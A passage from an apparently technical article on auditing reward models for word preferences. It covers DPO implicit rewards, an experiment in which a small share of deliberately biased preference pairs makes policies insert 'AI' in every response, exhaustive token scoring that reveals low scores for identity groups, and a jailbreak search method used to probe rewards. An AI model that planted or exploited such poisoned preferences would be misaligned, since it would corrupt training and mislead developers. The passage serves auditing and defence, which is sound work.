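Hahm and colleagues ran the same audit on a model that had no separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the chosen and rejected responses themselves, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right].$$

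This is the Bradley-Terry loss with the reward $r(x,y)$ replaced by

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)},$$

which researchers call the implicit reward. It is positive if training has made a response more probable and negative if training has made it less probable. To compute it, an auditor runs the response through the trained model and its starting checkpoint, adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens under each, and multiplies the difference by $\beta$. Anyone with both checkpoints can therefore audit a DPO model for word preferences using the same pairs as for a reward model.

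The implicit reward favoured the response with "AI" in 74.4 percent of pairs. It averaged −2.16 with the word and −2.68 without it. Both averages are negative, so DPO had made both kinds of response less probable, but it had reduced the probability of those with "AI" by less. Because $\beta$ was 0.1, the uplift of 0.52 corresponds to a difference of 5.2 in log-probability, which means training had typically made the version with "AI" about 180 times more probable relative to its partner than before. The factor is so large partly because it covers a whole response that repeats the word.

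### From 19 percent to 100 percent

The researchers then applied three optimisation methods and measured the share of responses containing "AI" on 500 prompts. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained the policy using the reward model's scores. DPO trained it on the preference pairs. Best-of-N sampling left the policy unchanged but drew several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward.

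The share of responses containing "AI" rose from 19.4% to 100% under both PPO and DPO. With best-of-N, it rose from 20% for a single sample to 60% for the best of 16. Response quality, again judged by GPT-4.1, also rose. In a version of the best-of-N experiment built on Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from 24.4% to 78.2%.

PPO training used a KL coefficient of 0.001, so the penalty for moving away from the starting policy was very weak. A developer who uses a stronger penalty might see a smaller rise.

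The trigger phrase wasn't necessary. A policy that Hahm and colleagues trained without it mentioned "AI" in 45.4 percent of single samples. If responses with "AI" always beat those without it, and every prompt had the same 45.4 percent rate, 70 percent of best-of-two selections and 91 percent of best-of-four selections would mention "AI". The measured shares were 65.0 and 81.6 percent, rising to 97.2 percent for the best of 16, so selection favored "AI" nearly as strongly as it could.

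These figures don't isolate the reward model's preference for the word, because the policy had learned to write good answers with "AI" and bad answers without it. Almost any reward for quality would therefore also have made the word more common. To separate the two causes, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B on ordinary conversations, which would not particularly teach them to use "AI" in their better answers. They trained reward models for both on the biased preference data and ran PPO. At the checkpoint with the best response quality, the share of responses with "AI" had risen from 10.0 to 21.4 percent for Qwen3-4B and from 11.0 to 15.0 percent for Llama-3.2-3B.

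This result is more relevant to someone auditing a reward model, but it is far less dramatic. The increase for Qwen3-4B looks real. If this experiment also used 500 prompts, the increase for Llama-3.2-3B is 20 responses, which sampling noise could nearly explain.

A small share of biased examples was enough to produce the effect. The researchers mixed them into the original HH-RLHF preferences and repeated the best-of-N test. When 5 percent of the pairs had "AI" only in the chosen response, use of the word increased about as much as with the fully biased dataset.

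Three reward-model designs intended to ignore accidental features of the data also learned the preference. On the matched pairs, the response with "AI" won 62.6 percent of the time with RRM, 87.0 percent with InfoRM and 96.8 percent with WARM. WARM's uplift was 0.64, almost the same as the ordinary reward model's, but its scores varied less, so the same advantage decided more pairs. Under PPO, the share of responses with "AI" reached at most 0.59 with InfoRM and 0.67 with RRM, but quality also improved less. GPT-4.1 scored their policies at 0.64 and 0.70 against the starting policy, where 0.5 means no improvement. WARM's policy scored more than 0.9 but used "AI" in every response.

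### Reward models that pass the audit and still spread the word

One possible safeguard is to use a reward model that has never seen the biased data. Hahm and colleagues tried four open reward models that scored well on RewardBench, a standard benchmark. On the matched pairs, all four gave lower average scores to responses with "AI". But when the researchers used them for best-of-N sampling from the original policy, the share of responses with "AI" still rose as N increased.

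The table shows why by comparing the average uplift on matched pairs with the average gap between responses sampled from the policy, both taken over all prompts.

| Reward model | Uplift on matched pairs | Win rate of "AI" on matched pairs | Gap between sampled responses with and without "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the biased data | +0.61 | 76.9% | +8.48 |
| Skywork-Reward | −4.52 | 24.2% | +31.1 |
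| SARM | −0.03 | 13.8% | +0.09 |
| URM | −1.57 | 12.9% | +6.54 |
| QRM | −0.36 | 30.3% | +1.02 |

The reversal described for Skywork-Reward occurred with all four outside models. The responses without "AI" often told the user to do something dangerous. Best-of-N sampling can choose only among the responses the policy generates, so it chose the ones with "AI".

This result shows that an audit with edited pairs can't establish whether training will change a word's frequency, even if it shows that the word earns no reward by itself. The frequency also depends on what accompanies the word in the policy's own responses. Natural pairs from the policy capture this, so an auditor needs them to predict a change in frequency. For the same reason, OpenAI's goblin comparison was well suited to predicting that mentions of goblins would increase.

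To confirm that quality was responsible, the researchers trained two more policies. For the first, GPT-4.1-mini rewrote the bad answers to include "AI" while improving their quality only slightly. For the second, it wrote answers with and without "AI" to the same neutral standard.

The slight improvement in quality was enough to create a preference for "AI", so best-of-16 sampling raised the share of responses with the word from 11.0 to 33.2 percent. "AI" appeared only in the chosen response in 22.56 percent of preference pairs and only in the rejected response in 0.66 percent. When only one response had the word, that response was chosen 97 percent of the time, almost as often as when the quality gap was enormous. A ranking records which response was better but not by how much, so a small, consistent advantage produces nearly the same labels as a large one.

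When responses with and without "AI" were equal in quality, the share of responses containing the word did not rise. The word appeared only in the chosen response in 5.74 percent of pairs and only in the rejected response in 9.21 percent, which fits GPT-4.1's tendency to prefer responses without it. Hahm and colleagues conclude that a word must be correlated with quality to spread. That holds for their judge, which didn't favour "AI", but if raters favour a word for its own sake, it can spread without that correlation.

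### Do human raters favour overused words?

Chatbots' frequent use of "delve" has prompted this suspicion about human raters. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) identified 21 words, including "delve", "intricate" and "underscores", that ChatGPT-3.5 used more than human scientists did and that had become much more common in biomedical abstracts without an obvious explanation. "Delves" rose from 0.21 occurrences per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024.

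To see whether raters reward the overused words, the researchers had ChatGPT-3.5 write two versions of the same abstract, one with at least three of the words and one with none. They recruited 201 participants in India and, after excluding careless ones, had 607 ratings of 30 pairs. Participants slightly preferred the versions without the words, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.174). In half of the pairs, "delve" appeared in the opening sentence, and about 58 percent of choices in those pairs went to the version without the overused words (p = 0.023). The other pairs showed no clear preference.

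This is nearly the opposite of what the suspicion predicts, though the test had problems. Juzek and Ward suspected that some participants already associated "delve" with AI. They also acknowledged that forcing a word like "surpasses" into an abstract that makes no such comparison makes the abstract worse. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), a study of a rhetorical figure that language models overuse, points out that Juzek and Ward left open whether human feedback was the source.

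According to a popular version of the theory, "delve" is common in the English of countries where AI companies hire raters, such as Nigeria. Juzek and Ward found no support for this in a collection of texts from different varieties of English. But the test was weak because the collection had only about a million words for most varieties. At the rate in biomedical abstracts from 2020, a sample of that size would contain "delve" about once.

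Juzek and Ward's second experiment, in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), was larger and better designed. They first had the base and Instruct versions of Meta's Llama 3.2-3B continue the same 9,853 half-abstracts, and looked for words that were more common in the Instruct model's output. "Nuanced" rose most, from 0.6 to 51.4 occurrences per million words. They gave each word a score proportional to its percentage increase, so that a text's total score measured how heavily it used these words.

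They then had the Instruct model write 500 abstracts from each of 50 sets of keywords. For each set they compared the abstracts with the highest and lowest total scores, and kept the 30 pairs with the largest score differences. The high-scoring abstracts averaged 7.2 and the low-scoring ones 1.7, with average lengths of 105 and 104 words. These are natural pairs, although the researchers selected them for their extreme scores.

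Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, 90 percent of them in Africa, to resemble the people who rate responses for AI companies. Participants preferred the abstract with more of the favoured words in 52.4 percent of the 4,039 ratings that remained after exclusions. A chi-square test gave p < 0.01, and Juzek and Ward concluded that raters systematically prefer such texts.

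The evidence is weaker than that p-value suggests. The chi-square test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, but they came from roughly 213 people judging the same 30 pairs. A second analysis used a mixed-effects model to account for this and gave the same average of 0.524. Its z-value of 33.2 tests whether the average differs from zero, when the relevant comparison is with 0.5. The reported figures imply a standard error of about 0.016, so the average is only 1.5 standard errors above 0.5, for a p-value of about 0.13.

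Other features of the design also make the result hard to interpret:

- The researchers removed every abstract containing any of the 21 words from their first study, to avoid a backlash against known AI vocabulary. The experiment therefore didn't test "delve" or "intricate".
- In pairs where the higher-scoring abstract contained "nuanced", it won only 46.6 percent of the time, compared with 54.5 percent in the others. Raters seem not to have favoured the very word that had increased most. The researchers noticed this only afterwards and asked for more data.
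- Abstracts with more of the favoured words may also have had different sentence structures. Juzek and Ward inspected the pairs and saw no clear pattern, but they could not rule it out.
- They suggest that hurried raters may use certain words as a shortcut for judging quality. Their exclusions removed people who failed attention checks or read too fast, and those people may be the likeliest to take the shortcut.

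Even if the 52.4 percent win rate is accurate, the preference is small. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that rate corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.10 for a whole set of favoured words, compared with the 0.61 that Hahm and colleagues measured for "AI".

### Correlations in ordinary preference data

Raters may like a model's general style without caring about any particular word. In a rating experiment in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), people compared human-written scientific texts with versions that a language model had improved. They tended to prefer the improved versions, especially for clarity and excitement. If raters choose such texts for their clarity, any word typical of the style will be more common in the chosen responses, as "AI" was in the keyword experiment.

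Hahm and colleagues leave open whether the effect arises in standard training, but at least one public dataset has a structure that could produce it. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) reports that half of the DPO pairs for the open model OLMo 3 match a chosen response from Qwen 3 32B with a rejected response from a much smaller model. Any word that the larger model uses more often than the smaller one will therefore appear more often in the chosen responses, whether or not it makes them better.

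Parikh's main result suggests that counting words in the preference data isn't enough to find such preferences. He studied which brands models recommend, using three open models whose developers had released a checkpoint after each training stage. He gave each checkpoint a list with the brand that models usually name first, such as Nike, and the one they usually pick when asked for advice, such as Brooks. DPO raised the probability of the recommended brand relative to the first-named one by 24 percentage points in OLMo 3 7B, 16 in OLMo 3.1 32B and 11 in Tulu 3 8B. But when he searched 260,000 of OLMo 3's DPO pairs for relevant requests for advice, the chosen responses named the recommended brand three times and the rejected responses once.

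Parikh suspects that the models picked up the preferences of the AI judges that decided which answers were better. He tested this on Tulu 3, whose preference data came from a single judge, GPT-4o. DPO moved its choices 8 points towards the brands that GPT-4o recommends, with a 90 percent interval from 2 to 14. However, he queried a later release of GPT-4o than the one that rated the data. For OLMo 3 7B, the timing of the change also depends on the measure, because the brands it names in sampled answers changed during reinforcement learning rather than DPO.

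Some word habits begin before any preference training. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models to pick a word, and 46 percent of the answers were "serendipity". In three series of open checkpoints, the largest shift towards the answers most models give came during supervised fine-tuning, and later stages changed little. This weakens the inference from Juzek and Ward's comparison of Llama models, because the Instruct version had gone through both instruction tuning and preference training. A reward model can also inherit preferences from the language model it started as, before it is trained on any comparisons.

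## Scoring every token in the vocabulary

Scoring every token doesn't require choosing a word to test in advance, whereas OpenAI checked for "goblin" because a researcher had already noticed it, and Hahm and colleagues chose the word "AI" themselves. Christian and colleagues gave ten open reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and supplied every token in the vocabulary, one at a time, as the whole response. They then sorted the scores to get a complete ranking of one-token answers.

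Any two of these answers form a pair that shares a prompt and differs in one token. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens contains about 8.2 billion such pairs, but an auditor can compare them all by scoring only 128,000 answers. Scoring every two-token answer is already infeasible, because there are about 16 billion of them.

The ten reward models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters. Nine were in the top twenty of the RewardBench leaderboard in January 2025, and the tenth was the best model with 2 billion parameters. Developers make a reward model by further training a language model, called the base model. Four of the ten used Gemma 2 as the base model, and six used versions of Llama 3.

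Since "love" is a sensible answer to the question, the tokens worth investigating are those whose scores have no obvious justification.

### The highest and lowest tokens

Two models from the same developer, GRM-Gemma-2B and GRM-Llama-3B, ranked the tokens quite differently. The table leaves out most variants in capitalization and spacing.

| | GRM-Gemma-2B | GRM-Llama-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Among the highest | "LOVE" (4.56), "felicity" (4.47), "sonder" (4.22), "Wonder" (4.19), "HOPE" (4.16) | "freedom" (3.36), "LOVE" (3.25), "LIFE" (3.20), "CONNECTION" (2.97), "imagination" (2.84) |
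| Among the lowest | Slurs, words for violent crimes, "Hitler" (−9.56), "ransomware" (−9.38), "pathologist" (−9.25) | Code fragments such as ".assertFalse" (−11.43), "homosexuals" (−11.31), "jihadists" (−11.06) |

Scoring every token can reveal preferences for words that hardly anyone would have put on a list to test. For example, GRM-Gemma-2B scored "sonder" above "hope". The writer John Koenig coined "sonder" in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own.

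The difference between the bottom of the Gemma list and the bottom of the Llama list more likely comes from the base models than from the preference training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, reports that the developer trained both models on the same preference data. Christian and colleagues had earlier attributed the bottom of the Gemma list to training for harmlessness and the bottom of the Llama list to training for helpfulness. The two vocabularies also differ, so a code fragment at the bottom of one list may not exist as a single token in the other model.

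Some of the other models gave extreme scores to stranger tokens. One Llama model with 8 billion parameters gave its second-highest score to the end-of-text marker, which is a practically blank answer. The lowest-scoring tokens in another model included "Democrats" and "Republicans", and those in a third included "Syria", "Venezuela" and "Crimea". A Gemma model with 27 billion parameters gave some of its lowest scores to "airlines", "semesters" and "droughts".

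In all ten models the distribution of scores had a positive skew, meaning that most tokens scored low and a few scored far above the rest. In GRM-Llama-3B, "freedom" scored about 6.3 standard deviations above the average, while the lowest token scored only 2.9 below it. This shape suits reinforcement learning, which pushes the policy towards high-scoring responses and so depends mainly on differences among high scores. An auditor can also identify the words a reward model scores highest more easily than tell which of two low-scoring words ranks lower.

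All ten models agreed with one another to some extent, but the degree varied widely. In a regression, models closer together on the RewardBench leaderboard tended to rank tokens more alike. A shared base model added only a little once the regression accounted for leaderboard position. An auditor who tests one reward model therefore can't assume that another with a similar benchmark score has the same word preferences.

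### Low scores for identity groups

The most troubling low scores went to words for groups of people. GRM-Llama-3B ranked "homosexuals" second from last in its vocabulary, and "blacks" was among the lowest tokens in GRM-Gemma-2B. Christian and colleagues suggest that such words appear disproportionately in the unsafe or rejected examples in preference data, so reward models learn to penalize the words themselves. This remains a hypothesis, because they did not count the words in the training data. The proposed correlation is the same kind that Hahm and colleagues deliberately created for "AI", but with the opposite sign.

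The reward model might give "homosexuals" and "blacks" low scores because they are dated plural nouns that many writers now avoid, rather than because they mention these groups. The scores might also be low because naming any group of people is an odd answer to the question. A fair comparison would use several terms for the same group and the corresponding terms for other groups.

Two other results make the innocent explanation less convincing. In a comparison with human rankings, the models also ranked the neutral phrase "Black people" very low. In a search for the lowest-scoring answers of two or three tokens, "Jews" appeared for both "greatest thing ever" and "worst thing ever". If the reward model had only associated the word with something bad, the word should have scored well as an answer to the second prompt. Low scores under both prompts look more like a general penalty on mentioning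 the group.

Such a penalty could make a chatbot avoid legitimate subjects. Christian and colleagues compare it with hate-speech filters that flag harmless sentences because they contain words like "Muslim". Whether it would have that effect depends on how large the penalty is inside a normal answer, which one-token scores don't measure.

### Sentiment and the wording of the question

To find out what the scores depended on, the researchers looked up the tokens in two word lists from psychology. One labels words positive or negative, and the other, AFINN-111, rates them from −5 to 5. Words scored higher the more positive they were, as they should when the question asks for the greatest thing ever. In eight of the ten models, a step from mildly to strongly positive changed the reward more than a step from mildly to strongly negative.

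When the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed on average. Negative words scored higher, and the relationship was steeper on the negative side. Only five of the ten models showed this steeper slope, so this half of the result is less reliable. Christian and colleagues liken the reversal to framing effects in people, who pay more attention to good features when choosing an option and to bad ones when rejecting it. They also suggest that asking human raters only which response is better may leave reward models too insensitive to differences among harmful responses.

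The ranking for "worst" was not the reverse of the ranking for "best". Many tokens, such as code fragments, scored badly under both prompts, and a few scored well under both, including "sonder", "depends" and "impossible". "Depends" and "impossible" are plausible ways to avoid answering either question, but "sonder" makes little sense as the worst thing ever.

This comparison gives an auditor an easy way to tell whether a word scores high because it suits the question or because the reward model favours the word itself. A word that suits only one of two opposite questions should score high on that one and low on the other. If it scores high on both, as "sonder" did, the reward model may favour the word itself, unless the word is an evasive answer.

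### Higher scores for frequent words

The researchers also compared each word's score with the logarithm of its frequency in English. In most models, more frequent words received higher scores. Positive words are common, so the researchers repeated the analysis, adjusting for sentiment.

| Prompt asks for | Models that favoured frequent words | After adjusting for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| The best thing | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
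| The greatest thing | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| The worst thing | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Christian and colleagues call this a "mere-exposure effect", after the human tendency to like what is familiar, and write that the adjustment did not eliminate it. The table supports this less clearly for "best", where the number of models with a significant effect dropped from ten to two, so sentiment may account for most of the original relationship. But the adjusted analysis could use only words with a sentiment rating, and a smaller sample makes real effects harder to detect. The evidence is strongest for the "worst" prompt, where common words kept their advantage in eight models even though the answers should have been negative.

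A frequency effect would probably come from the base model, which learned to predict common words before preference training. As the researchers point out, the effect could also make chatbots' writing more generic, because training would reward the more ordinary of two suitable words. A word audit should therefore compare "goblin" with words that are about as rare. Comparing it with "house" would mix the effect of the word with the effect of its frequency.

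### Comparison with human rankings

Christian and colleagues compared the reward models' scores with human judgments from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose between items from Wikipedia. The site turns these choices into a score for each item with the Elo method, originally used to rate chess players. The researchers had the reward models score the same set of about 7,500 items as answers to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?" The items averaged 2.1 words, so this test went slightly beyond single tokens.

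They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$. For two rankings of the same items,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

A $\tau$ of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The models' agreement with the human ranking ranged from 0.22 to 0.39 and averaged 0.29. Ignoring ties, that average means a model and the humans put a random pair of items in the same order about 64 percent of the time. Two different models agreed on about 78 percent of pairs ($\tau = 0.55$). Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

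| Item | Human rank | Average rank across the ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Technology | 47.5 | 633.5 |
| Electronics | 78 | 3,966 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Black people | about 203 | 6,591 |

The researchers say the models undervalue nature and technology. This is an overstatement for "Universe", whose average rank of 320 is still in the top 5 percent. The gaps for sexual activity and Black people are much larger and span most of the list.

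The website is an imperfect standard. Its visitors are volunteers who don't represent any population, they see a picture with each item, and they answer a slightly different question. Some items had very few comparisons. A model could also reasonably depart from the website's ranking, for example because its developer might want it to avoid sexual topics. But it's hard to think of a goal that would justify ranking "Black people" near the bottom. Most models also ranked "The Holocaust" substantially higher than people did, who put it last.

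### From one token to a full answer

The main objection to this method is that reward models learn from complete answers, so a word's score as a one-word answer may not predict its effect in a longer one. The score also depends on how well the word answers the question. For example, "freedom" may score well as an answer to "What is the greatest thing ever?" but add nothing to the score of advice about a leaking tap.

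Christian and colleagues tested longer answers on GRM-Gemma-2B with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a search method that other researchers had developed to find text that breaks chatbots' safety training. The search starts from a string of tokens, often a row of x's. It uses the gradient, a measure of how small changes in the input would affect the output, to estimate which token swaps would raise the reward. It then tries the promising swaps, keeps an improvement and repeats, without changing the number of tokens. The search for the lowest reward works the same way.

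The best results for "greatest thing ever" still contained familiar words, and code fragments still scored badly. In the follow-up, Christian and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that one-token findings carry over to longer responses. But putting Markdown's double asterisks for bold around "LOVE" raised its score from 4.56 to 9.05, which is evidence against that. The increase is over six times the gap between "LOVE" and "miracle", another of the model's twenty or so best single tokens.

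The highest-scoring short answer in the search, at 9.45, was "LIFE" with asterisks before it and a full stop after it, although "LIFE" alone was not among the model's top twenty single tokens. The search was not exhaustive and may have missed a better version with "LOVE", so this doesn't prove that the ranking of the words changed. But adding two tokens clearly mattered more than the choice among good words.

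A reward model produces a number at every token, but standard training uses only the one at the final token. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained seven standard reward models, six on versions of Qwen3 and one on Llama 3.1 8B, and tested how often they scored the preferred response in a pair higher. They did so 83.9 to 93.5 percent of the time at the final token, but only 48.0 to 60.1 percent of the time halfway through the responses. Guessing would give 50 percent.

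This result doesn't directly refute exhaustive token search, because a one-token answer is a complete response. The auditor can read its score at the final position, provided the answer closes with the same end marker used in training. The result does rule out measuring a word inside a long answer by subtracting the model's output just before the word from its output just after. In a standard reward model, that difference is mostly noise.

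Nikulkov also trained models for which the subtraction makes more sense. He added two terms to the Bradley-Terry loss, one penalizing differences between each intermediate output and the final reward, the other penalizing jumps between neighbouring tokens. Each intermediate output then approximates the expected final reward given the text so far:

$$r(x, y_{0..k}) \approx \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) \mid x, y_{0..k}\big].$$

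Here $y_{0..k}$ is the response up to token $k$. Accuracy halfway through the response rose to 88.9 percent in the largest model, while accuracy at the end stayed about the same. When a list of Fibonacci numbers had 10 in place of 8, one of these models lowered its score sharply at the wrong number.

Even this kind of model can't replace a comparison of paired outputs. The expected reward it predicts changes at a word if the word predicts a better or worse ending, even if the word itself earns no reward. In the keyword experiment, an early "AI" predicted a good answer, so the expected reward would have risen at "AI" even if the reward model gave the word itself no weight.

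None of these experiments compares a token's score on its own with its effect inside a full answer. An auditor could do so with edited pairs, as follows:

1. Choose about 200 words that each have their own token, with one-token scores from across the whole range and similar frequencies in English.
2. Put each word into full responses to many ordinary prompts, and calculate its uplift over the same responses without it.
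3. Rank the words by one-token score and again by uplift, and calculate $\tau$ between the two rankings.

With 200 words, $\tau$ would fall outside ±0.09 only about 5 percent of the time if the rankings were unrelated. A value of 0.15 would therefore be statistically significant but not very useful, because nearly 43 percent of word pairs would still be in the wrong order. Someone using token search to list suspect words would care more about whether the words with the largest uplift were near the top.

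A low correlation could come from the change of question or from the change from one-word answers to full sentences. A second set of pairs would separate these causes by answering the original question in a sentence, such as "The greatest thing ever is love" against "The greatest thing ever is freedom". If the one-token ranking held for these pairs but not on ordinary prompts, the change of question would explain the low correlation. If it didn't hold for these pairs either, the scores would apply only to one-word answers.

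### Two families of base model

The contrast between "love" and "freedom" in the two GRM models led to the follow-up study, which examined whether reward models built on Gemma and Llama differ in general, and whether the difference comes from the base models. It used the same ten reward models but replaced the three original prompts with 54. Half asked for something good and half for something bad, with variations such as "best" or "most good", "ever" or "of all time", and "in one word" or "in a single word".

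Christian and colleagues used dictionaries that psychologists had compiled and validated, rather than examining the top tokens by eye. The first dictionary sorts words into agency, which concerns individual goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and communion, which concerns relationships ("love", "family", "friendship"). For each model and prompt, they ranked the words by reward and took the median rank of each category. This makes the result less dependent on the quirks of individual tokens.

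On the positive prompts, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. On the negative prompts, both differences reversed. The effects were medium-sized, with Cohen's $d$ between 0.40 and 0.43, meaning the two model families differed by about four tenths of a standard deviation.

Llama models favor agency words only relative to Gemma models. In both families, the ten highest-scoring tokens included more communion words than agency words. Gemma models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama models averaged 3.67 and 2.33.

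A second dictionary covers five moral themes. On positive prompts, Llama models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. On negative prompts, only the difference for care reversed. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher whether the prompt was about the best or the worst thing. This pattern is hard to explain as a difference in values, since a model that valued loyalty more should rank loyalty words lower as answers for the worst thing in the world. It looks more like a preference for certain words regardless of the prompt.

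Comparing these ten models can't establish that the base model caused the differences, because the models came from several developers and often differed in their training data. Size also varied with the base model, since three of the four Gemma models had 27 billion parameters and no Llama model had more than 8 billion.

The researchers therefore examined the language models themselves, ranking 82 agency and communion nouns by the probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave each one as an answer. The same contrast appeared, including its reversal on negative prompts. It appeared both in the versions trained to follow instructions and in the purely pretrained versions, which had not been trained on human preferences.

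### A log-ratio score for comparing language models

To compare two language models over a whole vocabulary, Christian and colleagues treated the difference between them as a reward. The idea starts from the objective $J$ for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. For a reward $r$, a starting policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and a KL coefficient $\beta$, the policy that maximises $J$ is

$$\pi(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

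The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it doesn't affect the ranking of answers. Dropping it leaves the implicit reward from DPO. The formula also works when neither model was trained from the other. With Gemma as the starting policy and Llama as the result, it gives the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama.

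The invented numbers below show a practical flaw in the plain log ratio. Let $p$ be the probability of a token under the first model and $q$ its probability under the second.

| Token | $p$ | $q$ | $\log q - \log p$ | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Love" | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.10 | −0.44 |
| "Freedom" | 0.02 | 0.40 | +3.00 | +0.63 |
| A code fragment | $10^{-12}$ | $10^{-9}$ | +6.91 | +0.0000000035 |

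By the log ratio alone, the code fragment is the most important difference between the models, although neither would produce it in practice. The researchers fixed this by multiplying the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

$$\text{MWLR} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p).$$

The mixture-weighted log ratio (MWLR) gives a token a large score only if at least one model is likely to produce it and the two models give it different probabilities. Swapping the models changes only the sign of each score, so a single ranking shows which tokens each model is more likely to produce than the other.

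To validate the score, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to answer questions about the greatest thing with one of ten words, including "obedience", "hierarchy" and "duty". They then tried eight ways of scoring the difference between the original and the altered model on nine held-out prompts. When the prompt format matched the one used in fine-tuning, MWLR and three others put all ten words in the top ten. Without the matching format, MWLR tied for first with a version weighted by $q$ alone, and the researchers chose MWLR because it works in both directions. The altered model gave one of the ten words every time, so this was an easier test than detecting a training run that made "goblin" slightly more common.

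"Freedom" scored highest among about 85,500 tokens for the two unaltered models, at 0.50 in Llama's favour. "Love" was second from the bottom at −0.39, just above the asterisks for bold type. "That" came second from the top, probably because Llama began a full sentence more often, so the score can reflect differences in style as well as preference. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 combinations of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

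An auditor could apply the same score to two checkpoints of one model, from before and after a stage of training, to list the words whose probability changed most. The auditor would not need access to the reward model, but would find only words likely to appear at the position tested, here the first token of an answer.

### Training on the same preference data

The most direct evidence for inheritance comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves. They started from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and trained both with the same data, settings and standard Bradley-Terry loss. One dataset, from the developer Skywork, had about 77,000 preference pairs. They also drew subsets of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from another dataset, Unified Feedback. They saved the models every 1,000 training steps and repeated the exhaustive token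 search on the saved versions.

With the Skywork data, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the first saved version and narrowed over the next few. The Gemma model's score for "choice" rose and its score for "neighbors" fell, while the Llama model's score for "families" rose and its score for "accuracy" fell. The category ranks stabilized about a third of the way through training, and a gap remained at the end. Since both models were trained on the same preferences, the remaining difference must come from the base models, including their different sizes and vocabularies.

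More data helped in the Unified Feedback runs, where the researchers estimate that it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma. This estimate is rough because it rests on a few runs, one prompt and two categories of words. A preference for a rare word might take more data to correct, since few of the 100,000 pairs would contain it.

Two exceptions suggest that more training data isn't always enough. The GRM models showed a large gap between Llama and Gemma even though their developer trained them on more than 630,000 pairs. Their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text. It may also preserve the base model's preferences, but the researchers didn't test this separately.

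The second exception is Qwen2.5-3B, which the researchers trained the same way as the other two. It favoured communion words even more than Gemma did. Its gap with Llama did not narrow during training on the Skywork data, and the gap remained after 106,000 pairs of Unified Feedback.

Because a reward model can inherit word preferences from its base model, searching the preference data for a word may not show an auditor why the reward model favours it. Training a second reward model on the same data from a different base model would be more informative. If only one of the two favours the word, the base model probably contributes to the preference.

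After training on the Skywork data, the Qwen reward model had an odd, unsuspected preference. Its top-ranked answer for the greatest thing ever was "ERCHANTABILITY", a fragment of a word common in software licences. The score would matter in the policy's training only if the policy produced the fragment, which it would rarely do outside a licence.

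## Building pairs that differ only in the word

To measure how much the word "goblin" adds to the score of a paragraph about a failing script, an auditor needs pairs of full responses that differ only in that word. A policy rarely produces such pairs by itself, so the auditor has to make them by editing. Scoring "goblin" as a one-word answer doesn't show its effect within a paragraph.

### Confounding and treatment effects

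Suppose a policy's responses containing "goblin" receive an average reward of 5.0, and its responses to the same prompts without the word average 3.8 (invented numbers). The word explains the whole 1.2-point gap only if the two groups are otherwise alike. They probably aren't, because the word tends to appear in lively explanations, which may also be longer or better. Liveliness is then a confounder, a feature that accompanies the word and separately affects the reward.

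Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, treat the problem as one of cause and effect. Let $W = 1$ if a response has the word and $W = 0$ if it doesn't. For every response, imagine a version $y(1)$ with the word and a version $y(0)$ without it, identical in all other respects. Only one of the two exists, and the auditor has to approximate the other. The average treatment effect is

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y(1)) - r(x,y(0))\big].$$

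The same difference can be averaged over only the responses that have the word, or over only those that lack it:

$$\text{ATT} = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y(1)) - r(x,y(0)) \mid W=1\big], \qquad \text{ATU} = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y(1)) - r(x,y(0)) \mid W=0\big].$$

Deleting the word from responses that contain it estimates the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT), and inserting it into responses that lack it estimates the average treatment effect on the untreated (ATU).

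The raw gap between the two groups of responses equals the ATT plus an error due to confounding:

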